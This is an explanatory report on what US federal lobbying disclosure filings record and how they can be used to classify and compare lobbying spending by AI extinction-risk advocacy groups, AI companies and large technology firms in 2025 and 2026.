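# What federal lobbying filings show about extinction-risk advocacy in Congress

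## What a federal lobbying filing records

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires paid federal lobbyists to register with Congress and report every quarter on their clients, their subjects and the money involved. Congress first required lobbyists to register in 1946. The 1995 act repealed the older law and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*, replaced it with detailed reporting thresholds. The filings are public, and filers include AI companies, their trade associations, and advocacy groups that want binding safety rules for AI. Some of these groups warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

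Lobbying filings are the obvious place to start in measuring how large a presence extinction-risk advocacy groups have in Congress, because every filer completes the same form under the same law. Presence here means effort spent on Congress, which is mostly what the form records, though coarsely. It differs from access, which means getting a hearing from members or their staff, and even more from influence, which means causing a change in what Congress does.

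A lobbyist's employer files a registration (form LD-1) and then an activity report every quarter (form LD-2). A separate form, LD-203, is filed twice a year and covers political contributions. The registrant is the firm or organization that files, and the client is the party it lobbies for. An organization that employs its own lobbyists is both registrant and client, and it files one activity report a quarter. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client.

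### Who has to register

Federal lobbying disclosure depends on three definitions. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, defines a lobbying contact as an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about the subjects listed in the statute, which are broadly legislation, rules and policy. Exempt communications include answers compelled by a subpoena and simple requests for a meeting or for the status of a bill, as long as the person asking is not trying to influence anyone.

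Covered officials in Congress are the members, the elected officers of each chamber, and the staff who work for members, committees and the leadership. A call to a junior legislative assistant therefore counts just as a meeting with a senator does. In the executive branch, the U.S. Code's definition covers the President and Vice President, the Executive Office of the President, political appointees at the top five pay levels, senior military officers, and appointees in confidential or policy-making posts. It generally excludes members of the Senior Executive Service, the senior ranks of the civil service.

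A lobbyist is someone who works for a client for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Lobbying activities include the contacts themselves, as well as planning, research and other background work that the person doing it intends, at the time, for use in contacts.

The same person must meet both parts of the test to count as a lobbyist. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One contacts officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

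The 20 percent is also a share of the time worked for that client. A hired consultant who works ten hours for a client in a quarter reaches the threshold with two hours of lobbying. For a full-time employee, the client is the employer, so the threshold is a fifth of the job, or roughly 100 hours a quarter. A policy researcher who occasionally briefs Senate staff will usually stay below it, and the filings don't record such contacts.

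The filing requirement also depends on the amount of money involved. Since 1 January 2025, a lobbying firm has been exempt for any client that pays it no more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying, and an organization with its own lobbyists has been exempt if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. In both cases, the filer must also expect to stay within the limit. The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* lists thresholds of $3,000 and $14,000 for 2023 and 2024, and gives 1 January 2029 as the date of the next inflation adjustment. The $16,000 covers everything the organization spends on lobbying, including the time of people who are not lobbyists, so a small group with one part-time lobbyist and a research assistant can cross it quickly.

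Registration is due within 45 days of when the employer hires someone to lobby or that person makes a second contact, whichever comes first. Quarterly reports are then due on the 20th of January, April, July and October, or on the next business day. The reports for July to September 2026 are due on 20 October 2026, so as of early October the second quarter of 2026 is the latest for which a full set should exist. A registrant must report every quarter, even if it did no lobbying, until it formally terminates its registration. If a new lobbyist starts work for an existing registrant in early July, the registrant need not disclose the name until its October report.

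### Income, expenses and the three accounting methods

The U.S. Code requires lobbying firms to report a good-faith estimate of their income from each client, and requires organizations that lobby on their own behalf to report an estimate of their total expenses. The measures differ because a firm's bills to a client naturally reflect its work, while an organization lobbying for itself has no one to bill and can only add up its costs.

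The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate expect an organization's reported lobbying costs to include its lobbyists' salaries, overhead, the share of its association dues that pays for lobbying, and the fees of any outside firm it hires. Adding the firm's report to the organization's would therefore count those fees twice. If the chief executive flies to Washington for one lobbying meeting, the total should include the plane ticket, part of the chief executive's salary, and pay for the time an assistant spent writing the talking points.

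Under the U.S. Code, filers round these estimates to the nearest $10,000 if they are above $5,000, and for smaller amounts state only that the total was less than $5,000. A reported $10,000 can therefore mean any sum from just over $5,000 to about $15,000, and over four quarters the rounding can put a year's total off by as much as $20,000 in either direction. An error of that size matters a good deal for a small advocacy group, though hardly at all for a company that spends millions.

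Organizations, unlike lobbying firms, must also tick one of three boxes to show how they calculated their expenses. Method A uses the LDA's definitions, which exclude two large activities: lobbying state and local governments, and grassroots lobbying, which means urging members of the public to contact their representatives. As a result, the total may include only part of what an organization spends on a campaign. In one of the official examples, a company that wants a road built pays one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements asking citizens to write to their representatives. The company counts the cost of the plan but not the advertising fees.

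Methods B and C use definitions from tax law. Method B is for charities, which already report their lobbying to the Internal Revenue Service under section 6033(b)(8) of the tax code. Method C is for businesses and trade associations that calculate lobbying expenses under section 162(e). Unlike the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition, both tax definitions include grassroots and state lobbying, and filers who use them may not subtract those amounts. The tax definitions also cover fewer executive-branch officials. A filer who picks B or C must use it for the whole calendar year.

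This makes the reported totals hard to compare. Suppose a safety group and a trade association each spend $100,000 in a quarter on lobbying Congress and another $300,000 on advertisements asking voters to call their senators. If the group uses method A and the association uses method C, the group reports $100,000 and the association reports $400,000. Neither form lists the advertising separately, so a reader can't subtract it.

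### One filing, line by line

Encode AI (2025) is a short lobbying report for the second quarter of 2025, filed by Encode, an advocacy organization in Washington. The record describes Encode's work as "advocacy related to commonsense, bipartisan artificial intelligence policy". Encode is listed as both registrant and client because its own employees lobby for it. The client record has an effective date of 1 March 2025, so April to June would be its first full quarter under this registration. Encode filed on the evening of 21 July, which was the deadline because 20 July fell on a Sunday.

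The numbered lines are easiest to follow on a printed copy of the form, such as the *Lobbying Report* (2026) that another advocacy group, The Alliance for Secure AI Action, filed for the last quarter of 2025. Line 12, for a lobbying firm's income, is blank in Encode's filing. On line 13, for an organization's expenses, Encode reported $50,000, a rounded figure for an amount between $45,000 and $55,000. Encode chose method A on line 14, so the $50,000 excludes any money it spent that quarter on lobbying state legislatures or mobilizing the public.

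The filer repeats lines 15 to 18 for each general issue area, and each area has its own three-letter code. Encode used four codes and listed two lobbyists, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen.

| Issue code | Bills and provisions | Lobbyists | Bodies contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF (defense) | S. 2296, the annual defense authorization bill: an AI reliability program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and policies to reduce the risk of weapons of mass destruction in certain defense purchases | Gandhi, Billen | House, Senate, DARPA |
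| GOV (government issues) | H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act: federal and state governance of AI, digital infrastructure grants, preemption of state technology laws | Gandhi | Senate |
| LAW (law enforcement) | S. 146, the TAKE IT DOWN Act: notice-and-takedown duties, and funding to remove child sexual exploitation imagery | Gandhi | House |
| SCI (science and technology) | H.R. 1: preemption of state AI legislation; H.R. 633 and S. 146, the TAKE IT DOWN Act: provisions on AI | Billen | House, Senate |

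Preemption, which appears under two of the codes, is when a federal law blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules, in this case on AI. The four blocks list four bill numbers but only three pieces of legislation, since H.R. 633 and S. 146 are the House and Senate versions of the same act. Encode left the remaining lines empty, reporting no foreign entity with an interest in its lobbying, no affiliated organization that helped to pay for and direct it, and no relevant criminal convictions. It also listed no "covered position" for either lobbyist, the entry for certain government jobs held in the previous 20 years. In the same entry, the Alliance for Secure AI Action reported that one of its three lobbyists had worked for Senators Mark Warner and Michael Bennet and at the Department of Homeland Security.

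The U.S. Code requires lobbying reports to list bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", but the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate consider a bill number alone inadequate, because many bills are long and a client may care about a single clause. They say a member of the public should be able to learn the specific issue from the report alone. Encode names the parts of the defense bill it worked on. The Alliance for Secure AI Action listed seven measures, including the same defense bill, under one general phrase about AI regulation, so a reader cannot tell which of that bill's provisions its lobbyists raised.

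Even a careful filing does not show which members, committees or aides lobbyists contacted, or how many meetings they held. Line 17 identifies the chambers only as "Senate" and "House of Representatives." "Senate" in the GOV row could mean one phone call to one office or weeks of visits to forty.

The form also has no line for the client's position. Encode reported lobbying on "provisions related to the preemption of state artificial intelligence legislation". A company that wanted preemption and a group that opposed it could both have entered those words. Readers have to check a filer's public statements to learn which side it was on.

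The $50,000 is a single sum for the quarter. The report would look the same whether most of it went to the fight over H.R. 1 or to the defense bill. Any figure for what a group spent on a particular bill is therefore an outside estimate, usually made by dividing the total among the bills named or by assigning all of it to each one. The report also doesn't match the chambers contacted to specific subjects. The SCI row lists two subjects and two chambers for Billen, so readers can't tell whether he lobbied the House, the Senate or both on preemption.

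### How accurate the filings are

The Clerk and the Secretary receive the filings and can write to people who fail to file, but they cannot enforce the law. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia does that. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, checks compliance once a year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), published on 30 June 2026, is the nineteenth of these reviews. It uses a random sample of 101 quarterly reports, out of 71,497 filed for July 2024 to June 2025, a period that includes the quarter of Encode's report. GAO left out reports with no activity or with less than $5,000. It interviewed the filers and asked them for documents supporting what they had reported.

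Filers could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94 percent of reports, and in only about 2 percent of those did the documents differ from the reported amount by $10,000 or more. They could document all their issue codes for 87 percent of reports. When they reported lobbying the Senate, they could document it in 84 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for the House. They could fully document the names of their lobbyists for 80 percent of reports and partly document them for another 11 percent. The margins of error run up to 10 percentage points, so the ranking of these items is uncertain.

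A missing document does not prove that an entry is false, since the law does not require lobbyists to keep records. The clearest errors concern lobbyists' past government jobs. GAO estimated that 22 percent of reports, plus or minus 9 percentage points, may have failed to disclose a lobbyist's covered position properly, compared with 21 percent in GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025). A count of former congressional staff among AI lobbyists is therefore likely to be too low if it relies on the filings. Filers also amended nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them. GAO found that its own reviews for 2016 to 2024 had understated compliance on some items by up to 11 points.

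These rates describe federal lobbying in general. GAO's list of sampled reports includes filings by the software company C3.AI and the chipmaker Intel, but none by an AI safety advocacy group. Such groups tend to be new to filing, which might make them more or less careful than the average filer, and the review does not show which.

Enforcement is light. For filing years 2016 to 2025, the Clerk and the Secretary referred to the U.S. Attorney's Office 12,391 failures to file quarterly or contribution reports. Filers had corrected about 46 percent of these by December 2025. As of February 2026, the office had one full-time compliance coordinator and three part-time paralegals on this work. A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $200,000 or, on criminal conviction, up to five years in prison, but officials told GAO of no civil or criminal action against lobbyists under the LDA in 2025.

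GAO's review also covers only reports that were filed. The statute does not require GAO to look for organizations that failed to register, or to check whether registered organizations reported all their lobbying, and GAO treated both questions as outside its scope. The 94 percent figure is good evidence that a reported $50,000 was about $50,000, but it does not measure how much lobbying went unreported.

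## Which organizations count as extinction-risk advocates

Lobbying forms have no category for extinction risk, or even for AI. The U.S. House of Representatives publishes a list of 79 issue codes, including separate ones for tobacco and trucking, and filers report AI lobbying under whichever code seems closest.

Lobbying on the same subject can appear under different issue codes. The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, hired the lobbying firm Skyline Capitol in April 2025. In its *Lobbying Registration* (2025), the firm said it would lobby on awareness of AI's benefits and dangers, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", and chose the code for intelligence and surveillance. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.) The AI Policy Network's report on its own lobbying for the second quarter of 2026 used the same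 sentence under the codes for defense, trade and science.

Searching the text of filings works better for AI lobbying in general than for extinction-risk advocacy. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen counted AI lobbyists in *Generative Influence* by searching for "artificial intelligence" and its variants, which works because nearly everyone in the field uses that term. A search for "extinction" would miss the AI Policy Network, which wrote of "extreme risks", and other groups that prefer "catastrophic" or name only the bills they care about. Anyone who wants a total therefore has to decide which organizations to count before adding up their filings, and the total depends heavily on that decision.

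### Three definitions

Under a strict definition, a group counts if extinction or superintelligence is its central message. A middle definition includes any group whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI, even if it doesn't talk mostly about extinction. The term "extinction-risk organization" refers to groups that meet this middle definition. A broad definition includes every AI safety advocacy group, meaning any group that seeks binding safety rules for AI, even if it works mainly on deepfakes, children or jobs. Each broader definition includes every group that meets a narrower one.

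A group's public statements and its lobbying registration both help to classify it, but the registration is often too vague to be much help. When ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, first hired American lobbyists in 2024, the lobbyists described its business as "policy". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund registered as a nonprofit with a social welfare purpose, a description that would fit thousands of organizations. Public statements deserve more weight in cases like these.

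### Where each group falls

ControlAI is the clearest case under a strict definition. It advocates a global ban on developing superintelligent AI, citing the risk of extinction. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that the group's mission is to avert the extinction risks posed by superintelligence.

Not all of ControlAI's lobbying has been about extinction. Its British organization hired the firm Chamber Hill Strategies in February 2024, and a U.S. Senate (2024) record of the firm's first-quarter report lists four example bills, all on deepfakes or digital likenesses. The firm entered the same text under five issue codes, from copyright to defense. This report counts as extinction-risk lobbying if reports are classified by client, but not if they are classified by subject. However, classifying by subject would also exclude any report in which an extinction-risk group described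 its work in general terms.

The AI Policy Network meets the strict definition less clearly. It says it works to prepare the US government for powerful AI systems, and the only specific danger in its standard description of its lobbying is uncontrolled superintelligence. But it doesn't use the word "extinction" there, and many of the bills it lists concern chip exports. It would not qualify if the definition required a group to mention extinction explicitly.

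The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and PauseAI US also count as extinction-risk advocates because of their public messages. MIRI is a research nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and PauseAI US campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

The Center for AI Policy, for example, meets only the middle definition. *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, an entry in ProPublica's database of federal lobbying, quotes a registration to support legislation against "catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". This wording makes catastrophe the main concern without singling out extinction.

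The Center for AI Safety Action Fund belongs in the middle class because its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety, works on large-scale risks from AI, including deliberate misuse. In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who gave that statement more weight than the rest of the center's work could reasonably move the fund into the strict class.

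The Future of Life Institute is also a borderline case. Its lobbying registration describes a nonprofit focused on transformative technology, and it has worked on nuclear weapons as well as AI. But in October 2025 it organized a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It belongs in the middle category if its whole program counts, but in the strict category if only its recent AI campaigns count.

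The remaining groups meet the broad definition at most. In the second quarter of 2025, Encode lobbied on state AI laws and intimate-image abuse as well as weapons of mass destruction. The Alliance for Secure AI Action says its purpose is to educate the public about advanced AI, and its lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025 covered bills on chips, chatbots and jobs.

The American Security Fund describes itself as a nonprofit advocating for AI safety and biosecurity, which suggests concern about catastrophe. But a lobbying report that the firm Allegiance Strategies filed for it also lists the Kids Online Safety Act and several bills on deepfakes (U.S. Senate, 2026). It has the strongest case of the broad groups for inclusion in the middle category.

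The Open Philanthropy Action Fund is a doubtful case even under a broad definition of extinction-risk advocate. According to Legis1 (2026), a political news and data service, the fund filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026 involving the firm Kyle House Group, and neither specified an area of interest. Legis1 connects the fund with AI through Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now known as Coefficient Giving, whose stated goals include addressing safety and security issues around transformative AI. That grantmaker also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so the lobbying may partly concern something else.

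New registrants keep making it harder to tell which organizations belong in the broad class. Alliance for a Better Future, whose stated purpose is to advance public understanding of AI, has had an outside lobbying firm since February 2026. Legis1 also reports that a firm registered in August to lobby for Guardrails Action Inc. on consumer, labor and telecommunications issues. Neither registration shows whether the client wants binding safety rules, so it would be premature to include either organization.

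### Registrations and current status

The table is based on the federal lobbying registry as of early October 2026, supplemented by the ProPublica, Legis1 and Congress.wiki databases. Third-quarter reports were not yet due, so a second-quarter report is the best evidence that a group is still filing. A recently updated registry entry is weaker evidence, because a filer may update its details without having lobbied. Groups marked "Not confirmed" may or may not be registered.

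| Organization | Narrowest definition met | Legal form | Earliest known registration | Lobbyists | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Strict | Nonprofit (US organization) | February 2024 (British organization); July 2025 (US) | In-house and outside | US entry updated July 2026 |
| AI Policy Network | Strict | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | April 2025 | In-house and outside | Report for second quarter of 2026 |
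| MIRI | Strict | Nonprofit | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| PauseAI US | Strict | Nonprofit | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Middle | Social welfare nonprofit | September 2023 | In-house | Entry updated July 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | Middle | Nonprofit | 2023 or earlier | Outside | Filings through March 2026 |
| Center for AI Policy | Middle | Social welfare nonprofit | July 2023 | In-house and outside | Some registrations terminated; own entry updated February 2026 |
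| Encode | Broad | Corporation; tax status not confirmed | March 2025 | In-house and outside | Entry updated July 2026 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Broad | Nonprofit | Early 2024 or before | In-house and outside | Outside firm's registration signed March 2026 |
| Alliance for Secure AI Action | Broad | Nonprofit | October 2025 | In-house, probably also outside | Entry updated July 2026 |
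| American Security Fund | Broad | Nonprofit | September 2023 | Outside | Report for second quarter of 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | Broad, doubtful | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Outside | Reports for second quarter of 2026 |

Social welfare organizations, covered by section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. An advocacy movement may therefore include both a charity for research and education and a separate "action" organization for lobbying. A search for only the better-known charity can miss the action organization's filings.

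Names cause a similar problem. ControlAI appears in the registry as two words, under at least four client entries. Two are for the British organization, which had both an individual lobbyist and Chamber Hill. The US organization has one entry for its in-house lobbying and another for an outside individual, Nathan Morrison, who registered from the same street address.

The Center for AI Policy first appears as the client of two individuals, Jason Green-Lowe in July 2023 and Jakub Kraus in August. It registered to lobby on its own behalf in November. ProPublica also lists a terminated entry for outside lobbyists working for the "Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy", apparently the same group under its longer name. A terminated entry like this one doesn't show that the center's own registration has ended.

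The Future of Life Institute has used outside firms to lobby. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists four lobbyists on an early registration, and Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* identifies their firm as Dentons, with filings through March 2026. A second firm, BG Advocacy, has represented the institute since February 2026.

In-house and outside lobbyists overlap more than the table suggests. Three of the seven lobbyists the AI Policy Network named in its own report for the second quarter of 2026 also appear on Skyline Capitol's registration. For the same quarter, Skyline filed a separate report listing the same seven measures, in the same order, that the Alliance for Secure AI Action had listed two quarters earlier, so Skyline probably represents the Alliance as well.

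The registration dates in the table are effective dates, and a form can be signed months later. A *Lobbying Registration* (2026) by Neil Hill Global Strategies, an outside firm working for Americans for Responsible Innovation, took effect on 19 November 2025, but its signature is dated 11 March 2026, so a search in January would not have found this version of the form.

### Anthropic

Anthropic develops and sells the Claude AI models, and its leaders warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its chief executive signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, as did the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If such warnings were enough to meet the middle definition, all three companies would qualify.

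A better argument for including Anthropic is that it sometimes works on the same legislation as the safety groups. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among the company's main lobbying subjects in the second quarter of 2026, along with export controls and cybersecurity. Five measures in Anthropic's report for that quarter also appear in the AI Policy Network's: the annual defense authorization bill, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act.

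That overlap is weak evidence of a shared purpose, because the two may have taken opposite sides. Anthropic's wording is also more general than the Axios summary. The company reported lobbying on AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", and used the word "safety" only in naming a package of bills on children's internet use. It also lobbied on defense procurement, energy infrastructure and health care. Some of these subjects directly affect its sales. Axios also reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company in June.

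Anthropic therefore belongs with the AI companies under all three definitions. It may sincerely fear catastrophe, but it also has a commercial stake in the rules it lobbies on, and its filings give no way to separate the two motives. This classification greatly affects any total, because Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in that one quarter, about forty times what Encode reported for the same quarter a year earlier.

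### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation, probably the largest filer among the advocacy groups, is harder to classify because it is a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy and sells no AI. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* gives the subject of its registration as the "responsible governance" of AI and other emerging technologies. Neil Hill described its later registration simply as covering the regulation of AI, and chose codes for science, consumer protection and the computer industry.

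None of this makes catastrophe the main concern of Americans for Responsible Innovation, so the group meets only the broad definition. It is fair to include the group when looking at a particular bill, because a rule requiring companies to test dangerous models would reduce catastrophic risk whichever group lobbied for it. But the group also works on many other harms, so this is a poor reason to add its whole budget to the middle class. A total for the broad class is easier to interpret if it also appears without this group.

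### How the choice changes the list

Four of the twelve groups in the table meet the strict definition, and two of those have confirmed registrations. The middle definition adds the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Policy, for a total of seven, five with confirmed registrations. The broad definition adds the other five, all of which have filings, though the Open Philanthropy Action Fund may not belong there.

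When the lobbying began also depends on the definition. All three middle-class groups had lobbyists registered by the end of 2023, when debate in Congress about advanced AI was just starting. Among the strict groups, the first known registration dates from February 2024, and neither ControlAI's US organization nor the AI Policy Network appears until 2025. A chart of strict groups alone would therefore make extinction-risk lobbying look more recent, even though groups worried about AI catastrophe had been lobbying Congress since at least July 2023.

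## Reported spending compared

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two biggest companies whose main business is building AI models, together spent roughly $5.8 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Known spending by the advocacy groups that meet the middle definition, those mainly concerned with catastrophe from advanced AI, comes to about $0.9 million, so the two companies outspent them by about six to one. Adding Nvidia, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon raises the corporate total to about $74 million and the ratio to about eighty to one. Several of the published figures behind these ratios are wrong or incomplete and need correcting.

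### Counting the same money twice

An organization's own report should already include the fees it pays to outside firms, so adding the firms' reports counts that money twice. This is probably why there are two totals for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's lobbying in 2024, $270,000 and $490,000. If the $220,000 difference is outside firms' income, the lower figure is correct.

The error matters more for Americans for Responsible Innovation, because it spends more. Legis1 (2026) puts the group's lobbying since April 2024 at $2.81 million and lists three outside firms that received $600,000, $240,000 and $140,000, or $980,000 in all. If the $2.81 million runs to the end of 2025, the average is about $400,000 a quarter, or about $260,000 without the firms' fees. In its own report for the third quarter of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) disclosed $230,000, which is much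 closer to the lower average. The $2.81 million therefore probably counts the fees twice.

The group's 2025 total, which some tallies put at about $2.1 million, may also include double counting. That total would leave $710,000 for the last three quarters of 2024, or $237,000 a quarter, almost exactly the rate in the group's own report. Any double counting therefore falls almost entirely in 2025. Removing the full $980,000 would leave $1.1 million for that year, so the true figure should be between $1.1 million and $2.1 million, probably near the low end.

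Company totals have the same problem. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) covers an analysis in which the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the three companies spent $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia used a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two used the Lobbying Disclosure Act's. That doesn't explain the difference, because the reported figures already reflect each company's method.

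Outside fees are a better explanation. POGO's total was 23 percent higher than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. The companies' own reports for that quarter came to $4.4 million, so the gap was about $1.7 million in both quarters, as expected if lobbying firms charge steady retainers. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports that Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI paid them $330,000. Fees at that level would account for nearly half the gap, before counting any fees Nvidia paid.

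Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take one firm's report for the client's whole spending. A Legis1 summary puts Anthropic's lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2025 at $90,000, while Axios puts its total for the year at $3.1 million. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter and, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, $1.1 million in the fourth. That leaves about $1.6 million for the second and third quarters. Anthropic didn't spend much more than $1 million in any quarter of 2025, so it must have spent at least about $500,000 in the third, and the $90,000 was probably a single firm's fee.

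Duplicate and amended reports can also inflate a total. For the second quarter of 2026, the lobbying firm Kyle House Group appears on two reports for the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Legis1 lists $110,000 and the same four lobbyists for each. A firm normally files one report per client per quarter, so one of these is probably a correction or an accidental copy of the other. If so, the fund spent $110,000, not $220,000. An amended report, marked by a box on line 9 of the form, replaces the original. The two reports could still cover separate work, for example if the firm had registered the fund twice under different arrangements, but the identical amounts and staff make that less likely.

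### Spending in 2025

The table for 2025 mixes reported totals with estimates, because the published figures cover different parts of the year.

The comparison estimates annual spending for the four largest technology companies by multiplying one quarter's spending by four. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives third-quarter spending of $5.8 million for Meta, $4.4 million for Amazon, $3.6 million for Google and $2 million for Microsoft. This method is crude, but these companies' spending doesn't vary enough between quarters to change the overall comparison.

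PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, puts OpenAI's lobbying spending at $1.8 million for the first half of 2025. That figure can't be right. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), OpenAI spent $560,000 in the first quarter, so it would have needed to spend $1.24 million in the second. But UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't spend more than $1 million in a quarter until 2026.

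A later article, PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), describes OpenAI's $2.22 million for the first half of 2026 as nearly double an earlier figure. It dates that figure to 2022, before OpenAI had begun lobbying, which is presumably an error for 2025. OpenAI would then have spent a little over $1.1 million in the first half of 2025. Since its spending rose each quarter that year but never passed $1 million in a quarter, its 2025 total should be between $2.2 million and $3.2 million.

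The table uses $5 million for Nvidia's 2025 spending, which falls between two estimates. Infobae reports $6 million, up from $640,000 in 2024, but its series probably counts outside fees twice, because it shows $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026 when Nvidia's own reports total about $4.7 million. Reducing the 2025 figure in the same proportion gives $4.7 million. Axios describes Nvidia's spending of $1.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 as steady from the year before, and four such quarters make $5.2 million. Because Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying, some of the 2025 spending may have gone to state or grassroots lobbying.

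| Filer | Class | 2025 spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Network | Strict | $130,000 | One outside firm's income over four filings |
| Future of Life Institute | Middle | $360,000 | One outside firm's income |
| Center for AI Policy | Middle | $152,000 | January to June only |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Middle | $270,000 | 2024 total, as a stand-in |
| Encode | Broad | $50,000 | April to June only |
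| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Broad | $1.1 million to $2.1 million | With and without removing outside fees |
| OpenAI | AI developer | $2.2 million to $3.2 million | Estimate |
| Anthropic | AI developer | $3.1 million | Full year |
| Nvidia | Chipmaker | About $5 million | Estimate |
| Meta | Large technology company | $23.2 million | Third quarter times four |
| Amazon | Large technology company | $17.6 million | Third quarter times four |
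| Alphabet (Google) | Large technology company | $14.4 million | Third quarter times four |
| Microsoft | Large technology company | $8 million | Third quarter times four |
| Data Center Coalition | Trade group | $123,000 | January to March only |

The advocacy figures are the weakest part of the table. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* gives $130,000 as the income of Skyline Capitol, the network's outside lobbying firm, and some of that may be from early 2026. The AI Policy Network also has its own lobbyists, whose cost the table omits. The network's own reports should include Skyline's fees, so a spending figure from those reports would replace the $130,000 rather than add to it. The total includes nothing for ControlAI.

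The $360,000 for the Future of Life Institute looks plausible. Congress.wiki lists five quarterly reports and about $450,000 in payments from the institute to the firm Dentons through March 2026. An even fee of $90,000 a quarter would total $360,000 over four quarters and $450,000 over five.

Legis1 reports that the Center for AI Policy spent $77,591 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second. Legis1's running totals for the center are less reliable. One summary lists $483,720 in spending across nine filings, but attributes $531,720 across eight filings to one of the center's lobbyists, which is more than the center's total. The same summary assigns the full value of each filing to every lobbyist named on it, so adding up the lobbyists' totals would give nearly three times the center's spending.

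### Spending in 2026

AI developers' lobbying has grown quickly in 2026. A dash in the table below means that the comparison includes no amount for that quarter, though the filer may still have spent money.

| Filer | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (middle) | $90,000 | – | – |
| American Security Fund (broad) | – | $30,000 | – |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund (broad, doubtful) | – | $110,000 | – |
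| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | – |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | – | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | – |
| Microsoft | $2.4 million | $2.69 million | – |
| TechNet (trade group) | – | $440,000 | – |
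| NetChoice (trade group) | – | $60,000 | – |
| Data Center Coalition (trade group) | $420,000 | – | – |

The advocacy side has too little spending data for a meaningful total. The Future of Life Institute's $90,000 is an even share of Dentons' fees and excludes fees to the institute's second firm, BG Advocacy. Allegiance Strategies (2026) reported receiving $30,000 from the American Security Fund for lobbying on more than twenty measures.

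OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $9.4 million in nine months, well above their total for all of 2025. Even a new and much smaller developer can outspend most of the advocacy groups. Reflection AI (2026), a start-up whose registration took effect on 1 April, reported $290,000 for its first quarter, nearly twice what the Center for AI Policy spent in the first half of 2025.

Google's figures depend on which parts of the company are counted. Axios gives $3.57 million for the second quarter of 2026, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $5.3 million for Alphabet, Google's parent. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce money's influence in politics, also gives a higher figure for Microsoft, about $3 million compared with Axios' $2.69 million.

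Double-counted fees probably don't explain the difference. Issue One's first-quarter figure for Microsoft was $2.6 million, about $200,000 more than the company total Oprysko gives. Microsoft paid outside firms more than $772,000 that quarter for AI work alone, so adding those fees would have pushed the total above $3 million. More likely, Issue One includes subsidiaries that file their own reports. The table uses the lower figures for both companies.

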